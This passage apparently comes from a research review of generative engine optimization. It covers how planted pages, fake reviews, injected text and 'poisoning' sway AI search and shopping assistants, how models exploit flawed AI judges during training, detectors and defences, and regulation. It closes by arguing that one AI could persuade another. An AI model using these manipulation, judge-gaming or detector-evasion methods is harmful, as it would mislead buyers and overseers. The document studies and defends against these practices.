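A developer who watched only the scores would see steady improvement. The judge's error was harmless while few answers triggered it, but training made the model trigger it routinely.

The formula also shows that training can't reinforce an answer the model never gives. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) tested this by planting a flaw in a maths judge so that it accepted any answer whose final result wasn't in a box. The model began to exploit the flaw at step 150 of training, after the judge had accepted about 300 unboxed answers. In a run where the researchers hadn't first primed the model to write unboxed answers, it wrote only five in 76,800 attempts and never learned to exploit the flaw.

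Answers that exploit a model judge need not look like tricks. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) found that model judges were easily exploited during training on school-level maths problems, and that the answers that fooled them were ordinary wrong solutions. A filter for flattery or strange strings would miss such answers.

### Several judges, answer keys and people

Averaging several judges helps if they make different mistakes. In the citation example, if only one of three judges gives the bonus, an answer with an invented citation averages 5.67, less than the 6 for a plain answer, so inventing one no longer raises the score. If all three give the bonus, averaging makes no difference.

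AI judges share many errors. In Baumann and colleagues' tests, AI reviewers' scores correlated at 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with human reviewers' scores. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) studied training in which such judges supply the reward. When the judges shared a doubt, the trained model learned to refuse, and combining several judges into a jury didn't prevent this.

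In mathematics, giving the judge a reference answer removes much of the problem, because the judge can compare results instead of assessing the argument. Without a reference answer, judges struggle on questions they can't answer themselves. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* also reports that training a model on the agreement among its own answers worked as well as training it on an answer key, and didn't pass on a judge's faults.

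A new research paper has no reference answer to check a review against. Yang and colleagues suggest having the judge score the methods and results before it considers the writing, but they haven't tested this fix. They also want organizers to test every AI reviewer before using it, with edits that change only a paper's presentation.

Human reviewers also make mistakes. Baumann and colleagues cite an experiment at NeurIPS, another large AI conference, which found that about half of the accepted papers would have received a different decision from other reviewers. But people's errors vary more than a model's, so a rewrite that sways one reviewer won't necessarily sway the next. Among 8,015 ICLR papers with both human and AI-generated reviews, a randomly chosen accepted paper had a higher average human score than a randomly chosen rejected one about 82% of the time, compared with 71% for AI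 scores. This isn't a clean test of accuracy, because the people who made the decisions had read the reviews and may have discounted those that seemed machine-written.

Human checks also lose some independence if reviewers see a model's opinion first. For its 2026 conference, NeurIPS designed an experiment that randomly assigns reviewers to work alone, with open-ended help from a model, or with structured help. Senior reviewers then rate the reviews without knowing what help, if any, the reviewer had.

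## Whether edited pages change deployed assistants

Conference reviewers are given every submission, but ChatGPT has to find a seller's page and then choose it over reviews, retailers and better-known brands. In 2026, two research teams tested this barrier by editing a page, putting it back in a search index and running the full search again. Text inserted to manipulate a recommendation kept about three-quarters of its effect on average, while ordinary rewriting slightly lowered a page's chance of being cited.

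### Putting the search back in

*SAGEO Arena* uses its own engine, built over 171,003 web pages, and 300 test queries from each of nine datasets. A keyword retriever (BM25) finds 100 candidates, a reranker picks the best ten, and GPT-5 mini writes the answer. For each query, the researchers chose one of the final ten pages, had a model rewrite it without seeing the query, and ran the search again.

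| Edit | In the retriever's top 20 | In the final ten | Cited in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 100% | 50% |
| Main text, average of ten methods | 53% | 84% | 47% |
| Main text, AutoGEO's rules | 37% | 58% | 39% |
| Titles, headings and other labels only, average | 71% | 83% | 52% |
| Main text and labels, tailored to each stage | 75% | 80% | 58% |

The table also shows how these results can be consistent with AutoGEO's large gains in earlier tests. Its rewritten pages reached the model in only 58% of searches and were cited in 39%, so the model cited about two-thirds of the rewritten pages it saw, compared with half of the unedited ones. Some of that difference may be because the pages that stayed in the final ten were stronger to begin with. Still, rewriting seems to have helped once a page reached the model, but fewer rewritten pages got that far, which more than cancelled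 the benefit.

Many of those losses came from word choice. One rewrite replaced "sleeping" with "somnolence", which few people search for. AutoGEO's long additions also diluted the words that matched the query. With a retriever that compares meanings instead of words, the share of AutoGEO's pages in the top 20 fell only from 68% to 66%, so they would probably lose less in an engine that relies less on keywords.

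The test is also somewhat biased against editing, because every target page started in the final ten, so an edit could push a page out but never bring a new one in. Even so, the shopping results are discouraging for sellers, since all ten methods lowered the citation rate.

Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can It Reach the Generator?*, tested manipulation instead of ordinary rewriting. They used seven existing methods, including CORE and STS, to add text to Amazon listings. They ran 200 shopping queries with a keyword retriever and 200 with one that matches by meaning. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, reranked ten products and then recommended three of the top five. The main targets started in tenth place, so they could not be recommended without the added text.

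When the researchers kept the candidates fixed, as earlier studies had, the target was among the three recommendations in 28.5% of cases on average with the keyword retriever and 31.5% with the other retriever. When the altered listing also had to get through retrieval, the averages fell to 21.4% and 24.0%. The success rate of fixed commands to the model fell by about two-thirds, because the commands made the listing a worse match for the query. CORE's readable arguments and reviews succeeded about half the time under both conditions.

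Yin and colleagues also say that computer-searched strings fail at retrieval, before they reach the recommending model. But those strings succeeded in at most 2.5% of cases even when the candidates were fixed, so retrieval can't be the main reason they failed. The results come from a single small model that was given only titles and bullet points. Adding ratings or sales figures might have weakened the readable attacks too.

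The benefit that remains after retrieval may be smaller with newer models. In *Scoring Without the Engine*, Bajemon and Rochet (2026) retested rewriting methods from 2023 with supplied sources. Adding quotations, the best method in 2023, did not detectably differ from a neutral edit on six of seven engines, and the slight loss on the seventh wasn't statistically significant after correction. In a narrower test reported in *CITECHOICE* (2026), researchers replayed recorded agent searches and switched one page's layout between plain prose and headings with lists or tables, which shifted citations by 4.55 percentage points.

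### Four engines with few sources in common

A page owner also has to decide which engine to write for. In *Scoring With the Engine*, Tannenbaum (2026) recorded the pages that ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot, Google and Perplexity cited for 15 commercial questions on 6 June 2026. The four engines produced 589 citations to 528 different web addresses, and 96.4% of the addresses appeared on only one engine. The overlap was only slightly greater for whole websites, 89% of which appeared on only one engine.

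Tannenbaum measures overlap as the number of links two lists share divided by the number of different links in the two lists combined. The overlap between two engines answering the same question averaged 0.8%. On the ten questions that all four engines answered, it averaged 0.7%, compared with about 13% if each engine had picked at random from the four engines' combined links. No two engines shared any links among their first five. A seller whose page appears in Perplexity's answers therefore has little reason to expect it to appear in ChatGPT's.

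The lists also changed quickly. From 5 to 6 June, each engine's two lists overlapped by 33% on average. If the lists were equally long, about half the links survived overnight, or roughly 30% for ChatGPT alone. Tannenbaum hadn't edited any pages, so when a site owner's page appears the day after a rewrite, this turnover may be the only cause.

These figures are rough. The lists for 4 and 5 June were exact duplicates, which suggests that the collection system may have caused some of the later change. The questions were all about AI-visibility software, a field full of companies that optimize their own pages, and Tannenbaum discloses that he founded one of them. *What Drives AI Citations?* uses many more answers, 143,249 from ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity between 24 June and 21 September 2026, but its questions also cover only one industry, home internet.

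### Known brands and the shops an assistant searches

An AI assistant that retrieves a product's page may still recommend a better-known brand. *Incumbent Advantage* tested GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash on lists of ten skincare products, one from a real brand such as CeraVe and nine from invented brands. When price, rating, reviews and ingredients were identical, the models recommended the real brand in all 670 trials.

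The advantage was easy to offset, though. In head-to-head tests, an invented brand won about half the time once it had a rating 0.075 stars higher, a price 7.3% lower or 1.6 times as many reviews. These thresholds are estimates between the levels the researchers tested. Brand seems to have mattered mainly when products were otherwise similar, and real products usually differ in some way.

Wording could also break the tie. A description that cited an invented clinical trial raised the unknown brand's success rate from about 4% to 73%, which the researchers equate to an extra 0.17 stars. With Claude, the success rate rose to 55% for a moderate claim but dropped to 9% for an aggressive one. The real brand's share of recommendations fell from 100% to 20% when one invented brand used such claims, but recovered to 94% when all nine did, because the claims no longer set any product apart.

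These results all come from supplied lists, without live search. In a small test with a retriever, the result reversed when the retriever passed on only five of the ten products. It had ranked the real brand near the bottom for similarity to the request, so the real brand never reached the model. When the retriever passed on all ten, the real brand again won every time. A commercial engine might not rank famous brands so low, because it can also consider a site's popularity.

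*How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared Google's ordinary results with its AI Overviews and Gemini on 11,500 queries. Ordinary search was more likely to return popular, government or educational sites, while the AI systems were more likely to return content that Google owns. A little-known site may therefore find it slightly easier to appear in AI search, but it would also compete with Google's own services.

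Which shops an assistant searches can matter more than a product's description, because the description can't help if those shops don't carry the product. Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* reports an analysis by Jellyfish, a marketing company that sells a tool for tracking AI recommendations. When asked for toys, Amazon's Alexa for Shopping showed 177 brands, nearly all from Amazon's own store. ChatGPT recommended 24 retailers and Google's AI Mode recommended 37.

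### Where a single false page was enough

Journalists have shown that a page can get past all these barriers when it has no competition. Thomas Germain of the BBC published an article on his personal website called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs", citing a made-up contest in South Dakota. He said in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that the site gets little traffic. He reports in *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI* that the trick took 20 minutes and that ChatGPT and Google then told people he was the champion.

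Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that Google's data show a flat line for searches on this topic, which makes it easy to dominate. A simple formula shows how much this matters. Suppose an engine bases its answer on one page, and that a page of strength $w$ competes with $n$ rivals of strength 1:

$$\Pr(\text{chosen}) = \frac{w}{w + n}$$

An edit that doubles a page's strength from 1 to 2 raises its chance of being chosen from 1% to 2% if it has 99 rivals, and from 50% to 67% if it has one. A page with no rivals is chosen without any editing, so Germain only had to publish one. On an obscure topic, the model also has no other page to contradict the false one, and probably nothing in its training data either. The false footnote that Nestaas and colleagues planted about their own laboratory had a similar advantage.

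A question about the best running shoes is different, because thousands of pages already compete to answer it. But answers about popular categories can still be manipulated. Marketplace's *How easy is it to game AI search results?* (2026) mentions a researcher who invented a deodorant brand and got ChatGPT to recommend it over real products, though one success doesn't show how many attempts would fail.

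Someone facing competition can also publish several pages that make the same claim. Lasso Security, which sells protection for AI systems, built a website of gluten-free recipes that falsely claimed colloidal silver can heal coeliac disease. *GEO Poisoning Can Manipulate AI-Generated Answers* (Underhill, 2026) reports the results of 5,525 runs on five models. Llama 4 Maverick promoted the claim in 92% of runs when fake editorial articles repeated it, and in 98% when the researchers also used a list format. With both techniques, GPT-4o mini promoted it in 84% of runs, while Grok and Claude Haiku 4.5 consistently resisted it.

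The models evidently treated repetition as independent confirmation. Underhill doesn't say whether the models found the pages through live search, so the percentages may measure only how they handled false pages once they had them. Still, the models differed enough that a user's choice of assistant could determine whether they see the claim.

Companies can plant content in the same way to promote products. A brand might publish a "top ten" article that favours its own goods, or ask a question on Reddit and answer it from another account. CUHK Business School's *Can you truly trust AI recommendations?* summarizes a study of this practice by Chenxi Liao, Tony Ke and Xiaoyan Xu. The study uses a game-theory model to work out when planting content is profitable and who gains from it. It does not run queries on real engines or measure any effects.

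In the model, a firm knows whether its product is good, but buyers don't. Good products attract genuine praise, while weaker ones need planted content to get recommended. Buyers then check the product elsewhere, and they think less of any product, even a good one, if they discover that its firm planted content. If the weaker products are terrible, planted content harms buyers and makes good firms that use it look suspect. But it can help buyers find good products that few people have discussed when the weaker products are average, so a complete ban could make buyers worse off.

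That conclusion depends on buyers checking before they pay. Liao assumes many do, but a shopping agent that completes the purchase could remove that step.

### What the industry sells and what it has measured

By late 2026, many companies were paying for this work without strong evidence that it changes what live engines recommend. RTA Store, a family-owned cabinet retailer, paid US$15,000 to a startup called New Generation after noticing that language models had stopped recommending it, according to The Business Times' *How do you sell to an AI shopper?*. Its chief executive, Tyler Ackerman, expects to spend up to US$12,000 a month in the near future. The Business Times and Digiday also give figures for the size of the market, nearly all from companies with something to sell:

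| Figure | Source and its interest |
|---|---|
| 59% of 1,950 senior marketers in 14 markets were optimizing for AI search in April 2026 | Dentsu Creative, an advertising agency |
| Traffic from AI sources to US retail sites rose 393% in 2026 | Adobe, which sells marketing and analytics software |
| Visitors sent by AI brought in 53% more revenue per visit than others in July 2026 | Adobe |
| Meta's shopping agent, Muse, made 5.6 million requests in under two days in September 2026 | HUMAN Security, which sells tools for detecting bots and agents |
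| Agents could influence up to 20% of US online retail spending, or US$385 billion, by 2030 | Morgan Stanley, an investment bank (forecast) |

Adobe's growth figure doesn't show what share of all shopping visits comes from AI, and a small share can grow very fast. The revenue figure sharply reverses the previous year's, when other visits were worth 128% more than those from AI. But as Digiday notes, people who ask a chatbot for a product may already be closer to buying. None of these figures shows that editing a page brings in more visitors.

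Ackerman says that New Generation's changes worked. They included new code, an AI tool for answering product questions, and much more description, so even a real improvement wouldn't show which change helped. Toby Coulthard, who founded the AI marketing company Jacquard, doubts that such gains last, because models change "faster than our ability to try to game them".

Martinez sets out what a vendor would have to measure. For a page $d_s$ and an edit $T$, the effect on a metric $m$ is:

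$$\tau_T(m) = \mathbb{E}\big[m\{Y(T(d_s))\} - m\{Y(d_s)\}\big]$$

Here $Y$ is the engine's answer, and a test has to hold everything else constant or randomize it, including the query, the engine and the date. Comparing last month's answers with this month's doesn't do this, because answers vary by chance and rivals edit their pages too.

A shop with several hundred product pages could come much closer by editing a random half of them and asking each engine the same questions every day for several weeks before and after the edits. It would also have to choose products that don't compete with each other, or the edited pages might gain only by taking citations from the shop's other pages. None of the vendors in The Business Times article offers such a result.

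## Whether optimized text can be filtered, resisted or regulated

Suppose a company adds to its coffee machine's page that the machine heats up in 40 seconds. The figure helps buyers if someone at the company timed it and misleads them if a language model invented it. A filter that reads only the page can't tell which happened, because the sentence is the same either way. Knowing the company's motive wouldn't show whether the figure is true either, because an honest seller may also add a true figure mainly to impress a model.

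The designers of a defence have to specify what it forbids, and the defences published in 2026 differ on this. Some target false claims, some target persuasive language, and one treats every page rewritten for visibility as an attack. Wen and colleagues write in *Humanity's Last Choice* that editing a source isn't harmful by definition, since a clearer page can help users. To find out whether an edit did harm, researchers have to measure what happened to the buyer as well as to the page.

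### Promotion and harm to the buyer

*SafeGEO* measures the two separately. The researchers wrote 600 shopping requests for six kinds of product, including baby monitors and office chairs, and used ChatGPT's shopping research feature to collect candidate products and web pages. GPT-5.5 recorded each product's attributes and turned each request into hard requirements and weighted preferences, which the tested models never saw. Each product $i$ then has a utility score for request $q$:

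$$U_q(i) = \alpha\,\kappa_q(i) + (1-\alpha)\sum_j w_j\, g_j(i) - \lambda R_q(i)$$

Here $\kappa_q(i)$ is the share of hard requirements the product meets, $g_j(i)$ is how well it satisfies preference $j$, $w_j$ is that preference's weight, and $R_q(i)$ adds up penalties for problems such as missing evidence or safety concerns. The constants $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ set the balance among these terms. A product that meets every hard requirement always ranks above one that fails any, and the score orders the rest. Nothing a seller writes can change this ranking. A promotion counts as harmful if an edit lifts a product that fails a requirement or is worse than the buyer's best option.

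In the paper's running example, a seller claims on its page that the cheapest plan of CanopyMeet Pilot, a meeting-transcription tool, includes single sign-on, which lets staff log in with their company account. A pricing page among the same sources contradicts this. If the model relies on the seller's claim, a buyer who needs single sign-on gets an unsuitable product.

Each test edited the page of one inferior product and left the other sources truthful. The control was a truthful page in the same ten-line format, which kept the product's main drawback. This table averages the eight edits designed to look realistic:

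| Model | Inferior product in top three: truthful → edited | First choice breaks a requirement: truthful → edited | A best match in top three: truthful → edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.4% → 79.6% | 16.9% → 75.6% | 71.2% → 67.9% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 8.1% → 78.3% | 24.2% → 83.7% | 61.2% → 60.8% |
| Devstral Small 2 | 12.7% → 90.9% | 41.1% → 90.7% | 50.7% → 47.9% |

The harm depends on who makes the final choice. An agent that buys the first item would usually buy a product that fails a requirement, while a person who reads all three recommendations would be nearly as likely as before to see a best match. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a larger model, did only slightly better, putting the inferior product in its top three 72.6% of the time.

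A ban on false statements wouldn't stop all such manipulation. One of the eight edits consists of weakly relevant praise, such as awards and popularity, and prominent formatting, and it put the inferior product in Gemma's top three 79% of the time. The product still reached the top three in 59% of cases when Gemma's answer acknowledged its shortcoming, compared with 93% when the answer did not.

### Detecting optimized pages

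A search company could try to detect optimized pages before they reach the model. *GEO-Flag* (Chu, Leng and colleagues, 2026) introduced a test set of 3,200 pages for this purpose. The unoptimized pages included human-written pages from before October 2022, versions of those pages that a model polished for grammar and phrasing, and pages that a model wrote from summaries. The optimized pages came from eight families of methods, including the 2023 rewrites, AutoGEO and edits by human annotators.

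Many existing detectors seem to have recognized AI writing rather than optimization. Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector, performed well overall, but its published scores imply that it flagged about 81% of unoptimized AI-written pages, compared with about 4% of unoptimized pages that began as human writing. Gemini 3.5 Flash, when asked directly, caught only 4% of hand-optimized pages.

To correct this, Chu and colleagues trained a small classifier on pairs of pages. They trained its score to rise when a GEO method edited a page and to stay about the same when a model only polished the grammar. Accuracy rose from 84% to 93%, but the published scores imply that the classifier still wrongly flags about 12% of unoptimized AI-written pages and 1% of unoptimized pages that began as human writing.

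The researchers then ran the classifier on 10,095 live pages that Google Search and Gemini had returned for 1,000 real queries, and it flagged 8.9% of them. If half of all the pages were ordinary AI-written text, false alarms alone could produce a rate of about 6%. The classifier flagged 7.0% of pages last modified in 2024 and 16.4% of those last modified in 2026. False alarms at the test-set rate couldn't explain all of the 2026 figure, but only about a fifth of the pages had a usable date. Chu and colleagues call these results estimates because nobody knows which owners had optimized their pages.

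*SCI-Defense* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) screens listings for persuasion. A model scores each listing from 0 to 1 on five devices: appeals to authority, claims of popularity, urgency, attacks on rivals, and a guided story that ends in a verdict. The score should be high for a listing full of endorsements but low for a plain safety certification. The system moves a listing that scores 0.8 on any one device to the bottom of the ranking and records which device caused the flag so that the seller can appeal.

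On text from CORE, the method that generates fake customer reviews, the system caught 90% of the reasoning passages and 96% of the reviews, and it wrongly flagged 1.2% of honest texts. Most of the misses were on web passages, where it caught only 50% and 77%. It also fails on text that contains no argument, including rewrites that only sound confident. Some of the researchers also worked on CORE, and the paper's affiliations include TopCited.ai, a GEO vendor.

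Even a false-alarm rate of 1.2% can be expensive. If $p$ is the share of listings that are manipulated, $r$ the share of those that the filter catches, and $f$ the false-alarm rate, then:

$$\Pr(\text{manipulated} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{rp}{rp + f(1-p)}$$

If a filter catches 93% of manipulated listings and wrongly flags 1.2% of honest ones, about 80% of its flags are correct when one listing in 20 is manipulated, but only 7% are correct when one in 1,000 is. At the lower rate, a shop that demoted every flagged listing would demote far more honest listings than manipulated ones.

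Sellers can also optimize their text to evade detectors. *Responsible Generative Engine Optimization* (Huang, Cheng and Zeng, 2026) proposes generating text that ranks higher and seems less manipulative to readers. The method is meant to protect consumers' trust and includes steps to keep the facts consistent, but it would also help a dishonest seller hide an intent to manipulate.

### Filtering false claims

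Zheng, Zhao and Yang (2026), in *Counter-GEO-Bench*, accept optimized text that keeps the facts but not text that adds misinformation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrote each test page twice, once preserving its facts and once adding a specific falsehood with fabricated support. The benchmark has 247 questions. Without a defence, the false claims had a success rate of 55.7% across three open models, counting answers that hedged or also gave the truth as half a success.

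General safety filters barely helped. Llama Guard 3 reduced the rate by 3.2 percentage points, and Granite Guardian's reduction of 1.7 points wasn't statistically significant. Both flagged under 1% of the misleading passages, because they are designed to detect harmful content such as abuse, and these passages read like ordinary information.

Zheng and colleagues trained a much smaller detector, C-GEO Guard, on pairs of honest and misleading rewrites. It converts a passage to an embedding, compares it with the average embedding for each type of misleading rewrite, and removes the passage if the match is too close. This cut the success rate to about 29%, while the answers' average quality rating stayed at about 4.5 out of 5. The detector also worked on rewrites by GPT-5.5. But it has learned how models tend to present a planted falsehood and doesn't look anything up, so a true claim in the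 same style might also trigger it.

### Simplifying pages and shuffling lists

A platform can also keep every listing but weaken its sales pitch. It can have a model paraphrase all the listings before ranking them, which breaks up tuned strings and softens arguments, or it can cut every listing short. In a test on 120 queries, Yu and colleagues found that paraphrasing and truncation blocked about as many attacks as their own detector. However, because these methods also change or remove useful details, they pushed 4.0% to 4.5% of honest items out of the top three, compared with 0.6% for the detector.

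Reducing each page to labelled fields goes further. In Wang's experiments with software tools, a small model was much more likely to choose a tool that could do the job when the descriptions labelled each tool's limits and left out sales text. Labelled fields remove praise, but they can't remove false claims about a product's features, so CanopyMeet's seller could still falsely enter "yes" in a field for single sign-on.

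Averaging over item orders corrects for position bias without rejecting any pages. Suppose a ranker gives product $i$ in position $k$ a score of $t_i + b_k$, where $t_i$ depends on the text and $b_k$ on the position. If the platform runs the ranker on many shuffled lists, each product's average score approaches $t_i + \bar b$, where $\bar b$ is the average position bonus. This bonus is the same for every product, so it can't affect the ranking. Telling agents to ignore position failed in ACES, the mock shop, but shuffling works without the model having to follow such an instruction.

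Shuffling a list should weaken strings tuned to one arrangement of it, but the feedback search in *GEO-Bench* (2026) showed that persuasive text keeps most of its advantage. Shuffling also takes more computing, since ten orders require ten runs.

### Training the system to discount promotion

The largest reported reduction comes from Li, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation*. Their system, GEO Defender, trains a reranker to prefer a page's original version to its optimized one. They measure how far training changes the chance of ranking page $d$ first:

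$$r_\theta(q,d) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(d \mid q)}{\pi_0(d \mid q)}$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the original reranker's probability for the page and $\pi_\theta$ is the trained reranker's, both calculated over the candidates for query $q$. A negative value means training demoted the page. Training lowers this value for an optimized page relative to the original page and another relevant page, and keeps the values for those two unoptimized pages similar.

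Some optimized pages still get through, so the model that writes the answer also receives written guidance. Another model writes this guidance after comparing answers that relied on an optimized page with answers that avoided it. The guidance covers warning signs, harmless pages that look optimized, and the need to keep enough evidence. The answering model's weights don't change, so the method also works with commercial models.

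Across five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, the share of answers that used the optimized page fell from 50.3% to 6.2%. Use of the other pages, measured relative to answers from an unaltered set, rose from 87.8% to 94.1%. A simple warning in the prompt reduced use of the optimized page only to 47.0%. With GPT-5.5, the warning also lowered use of the other pages from 89.7% to 71.7%, so it seems to have made the model less likely to rely on sources in general.

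This reduction badly hurts honest optimizers. Li and colleagues describe their attack pages as faithful to the originals, and the methods they defend against include the 2023 rewrites and AutoGEO. A charity that used the same methods to make accurate health advice clearer could lose its place in the answer, and the figure for other pages wouldn't include that loss. The defence seems to do more than cancel an unfair advantage. It leaves optimized pages in 6.2% of answers, while the average page would appear in 10% even if every answer used just one of the ten candidates.

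### Checking claims against independent sources

Checking a claim is the most direct way to tell a real statistic from an invented one, but the check needs evidence that the seller doesn't control. NeMo Self-Check, a defence in *Counter-GEO-Bench*, has the answering model check whether the retrieved passages support its draft. The misleading page is one of those passages, so it can serve as support for its own false claim. With a Qwen model, the check blocked 3.2% of the answers based on misleading pages and 4.9% of those based on clean pages. With Llama 4 Scout, it blocked 98.4% of the answers based on clean pages.

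*SafeGEO* includes a more successful version, in which the model has to list the evidence for and against each important claim before ranking the products. In the CanopyMeet case, it would record that the pricing page contradicts the seller. Listing the evidence reduced how often the inferior product appeared in the top three, from 80% to 50% with Gemma, from 78% to 39% with Qwen, and from 91% to 73% with Devstral. A best match appeared slightly more often with Gemma and clearly more often with Qwen, but less often with Devstral.

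When the models were asked only to give reasons and citations with their recommendations, the inferior product appeared more often with two of the three models. Telling the models to disregard instructions inside sources changed the rate by three points or less, since most of the edits contained no instructions. Even with the full evidence check, the inferior product reached the top three far more often than it did with a truthful page.

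Citations on a page can't replace independent checking. A company can publish a claim on one website and cite it on another. Chu and colleagues examined 6,663 citations on the live pages their classifier had flagged and rated 69% as hard to verify, mostly because the cited sites had little editorial accountability. They rated the accountability and accessibility of each source, but did not assess whether it supported the claim.

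### Rules in force and rules proposed

Existing rules mostly cover deception and hidden payment, whether a person or an AI reads the text. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) requires clear labels on paid advertisements. Since October 2024, an FTC rule has banned businesses from creating reviews by people who don't exist or never used the product. CORE's invented air-fryer review looks like a clear example. EU law bans fake consumer reviews and search results that hide payment for a higher rank. A ban on hidden payment is harder to apply to a GEO consultant's fee, because the money doesn't go to the search engine.

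Google's spam policies for web search prohibit hidden text and mass-produced pages meant to manipulate rankings. A page must be eligible for ordinary search to appear in Google's AI features, so removing it from search would also remove it from those features. But platforms also encourage some optimization. According to Chu and colleagues, Amazon tells sellers that understanding how its AI shopping assistant interprets product information can help them write better listings.

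Enforcement specifically against text aimed at models is harder to find. In an ICML position paper on GEO's underexamined risks, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) cite a Microsoft report on hidden prompts in "Summarize with AI" links that steered assistants toward particular companies. They also cite an incident in China in which models allegedly recommended fictitious or poor products after GEO-style poisoning. They don't describe a regulator imposing a penalty in either case.

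The position paper proposes rules for the answer itself. Its argument about concentration starts from the retrieval cutoff. If an engine passes only its top few pages to the model, a tiny change in score can move a source into or out of answers that many users see. Users can't challenge the choice because they never see the excluded sources. The researchers tested seven OpenAI and Gemini models on 30 pairs of questions that differed only in wording. With the Gemini models, every rewording changed which websites the answer cited.

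The researchers want engines to explain why sources appear and to let users see alternative evidence. Regulators would require a general description of how each engine selects sources, and outside auditors would send the same questions to several engines daily for two weeks and then weekly. They estimate that an audit through public programming interfaces would cost $50 to $300.

Wen, Zhang and colleagues want a label on any answer whose evidence has a material commercial connection. Critics reply that such labels would often be wrong and would make people distrust accurate information. The researchers acknowledge the risk of error and would apply labels only when there are clear signals, such as affiliate links or a page's own "sponsored" markup. This would reduce false labels, but it would mainly catch publishers who already disclose their interests, because those who hide a commercial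 tie leave no such signal. The researchers therefore also ask platforms to demote or exclude sources that conceal their influence, though platforms would still have to detect them.

They see a case for disclosure even with better filters, because accurate text can still come from someone with a product to sell. Labels could also affect agents directly, as the "Sponsored" label did in most of Wang's tests.

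### Whether limits would protect established brands

Supporters of GEO, who see it as a chance for small sites, could argue that limits on optimization would protect established companies. *Incumbent Advantage* partly supports this argument, because the models it tested always recommended the real brand when products were otherwise identical. A platform that reduced listings to plain attributes but kept the brand names would create more cases where products differ only by brand.

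Chu and colleagues' classifier flagged 11 of the 54 Amazon pages in their live sample, but none of the 106 Cleveland Clinic pages or 73 Healthline pages. If an engine demoted every flagged page, it would hurt sellers, including any with accurate listings, more than large health publishers.

The objection is weaker against a ban on invented evidence. In *Incumbent Advantage*, the description that helped the unknown brand beat the famous one cited a clinical trial that never happened. A small company would lose that advantage if such claims were banned, but it could still publish real test results and compete on quality. It could also compete on price, since a modest discount was enough to offset the famous brand's advantage.

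## How readily one model can write what another finds convincing

A language model wrote much of the successful text in these experiments, including CORE's fake customer reviews, the mousepad title that drew buyers away from other brands, and the rewritten abstracts that raised AI reviewers' scores. The researchers mostly had sellers and authors in mind, but an AI system could use the same methods to get another system to pick its tool or accept its claim.

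The inference from commerce to persuasion between AI systems has four steps:

1. A model can write text that changes another model's choice.
2. It needs little or no feedback from the reader model.
3. The text also works on models it wasn't tuned on.
4. The text reads as ordinary prose, so simple filters let it through.

If all four hold, an AI system that set out to sway others could do so easily. This is a claim only about ability, since in nearly all of this research a person supplied the goal and the writing model followed an instruction. *Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about two earlier studies of persuasion between AI agents.

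### The evidence for each step

The clearest evidence that a model can write text another model finds convincing comes from the shared test in *GEO-Bench* (2026), where an 8-billion-parameter model's snippets lifted 24% of the targets to first place. Those snippets came from a search that used feedback, but feedback may not be necessary. The content-improvement rewrites, whose writer never saw a ranking, gained somewhat less on the main ranker, though the difference wasn't statistically significant after correcting for the many pairs of methods compared. The two methods tied when GPT-4o mini was the reader. Neither had received feedback from GPT-4o mini, so the tie also shows how much the search's advantage depended on access to the reader.

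The snippets worked about as well on two other small open models, but on GPT-4o mini their gain fell by nearly half, to 0.096. The ranking of methods from strongest to weakest changed less, with correlations of 0.84 to 0.94 between each pair of language-model readers.

The evidence is most mixed on whether the text passes as ordinary prose. Perplexity filters miss it, and for three of the best rewrites, more than 90% of the targets that reached first place also got past a model judge set to a low false-alarm rate. But the judge's scores separated edited from original text at least moderately well for every method that gained 0.05 or more. Nobody had tuned the text to fool the judge, and text tuned to do so might get past it more often.

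### Do models prefer what models write?

Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, tested whether models favour model-written text even when nobody has tuned the text to them. They collected descriptions of 109 products from a shopping site, 100 scientific abstracts and 250 film plots from Wikipedia. Five models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2.5 72B) each wrote a competing version of every text.

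For products, GPT-4 first reduced the human description to a list of features without sales prose, and the writing model worked from that list and the product's title. For papers, the writing model read everything except the abstract and wrote a new one of about the same length. For films, it received only the title and year.

The same five models then chose between the human and model versions of each item, in both orders. *AI-AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024), the first version of the study, prints the shopping prompt, which demands a single choice "even if the product being described is more or less functionally identical". Human research assistants made the same choices without knowing who had written what. This table shows how often each group chose the item with the model-written description:

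| Item | Writing model | People | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | GPT-4 | 36% | 89% |
| Products | GPT-3.5 | 29% | 66% |
| Papers | GPT-4 | 61% | 78% |
| Papers | GPT-3.5 | 49% | 60% |
| Films | GPT-4 | 58% | 70% |
| Films | GPT-3.5 | 57% | 56% |

The gap is very large for products, moderate for papers and inconsistent for films. The film comparison is also the hardest to interpret, because a model writing from memory may describe different events from those in the Wikipedia summary, and a reader could prefer one version for its events.

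Position bias probably hides some of the preference. Suppose a model decides 80% of pairs by taking whichever item comes first, and picks the model-written text in 90% of the rest. Over both orders, the first kind of decision splits evenly, so its measured preference is:

$$0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.9 = 58\%$$

The human baseline is the weakest part of the study. Only 13 assistants took part, six for each kind of item, and Laurito and colleagues call the result preliminary. Other studies suggest that people are closer to indifferent. In *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025), human readers gave 51% of their clicks to model-written advertisements and 49% to human-written ones. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found no consistent difference in how well models and people persuade human audiences. If people chose GPT-4's product descriptions 51% of the time instead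 of 36%, the gap would shrink from 53 points to 38, which is still large.

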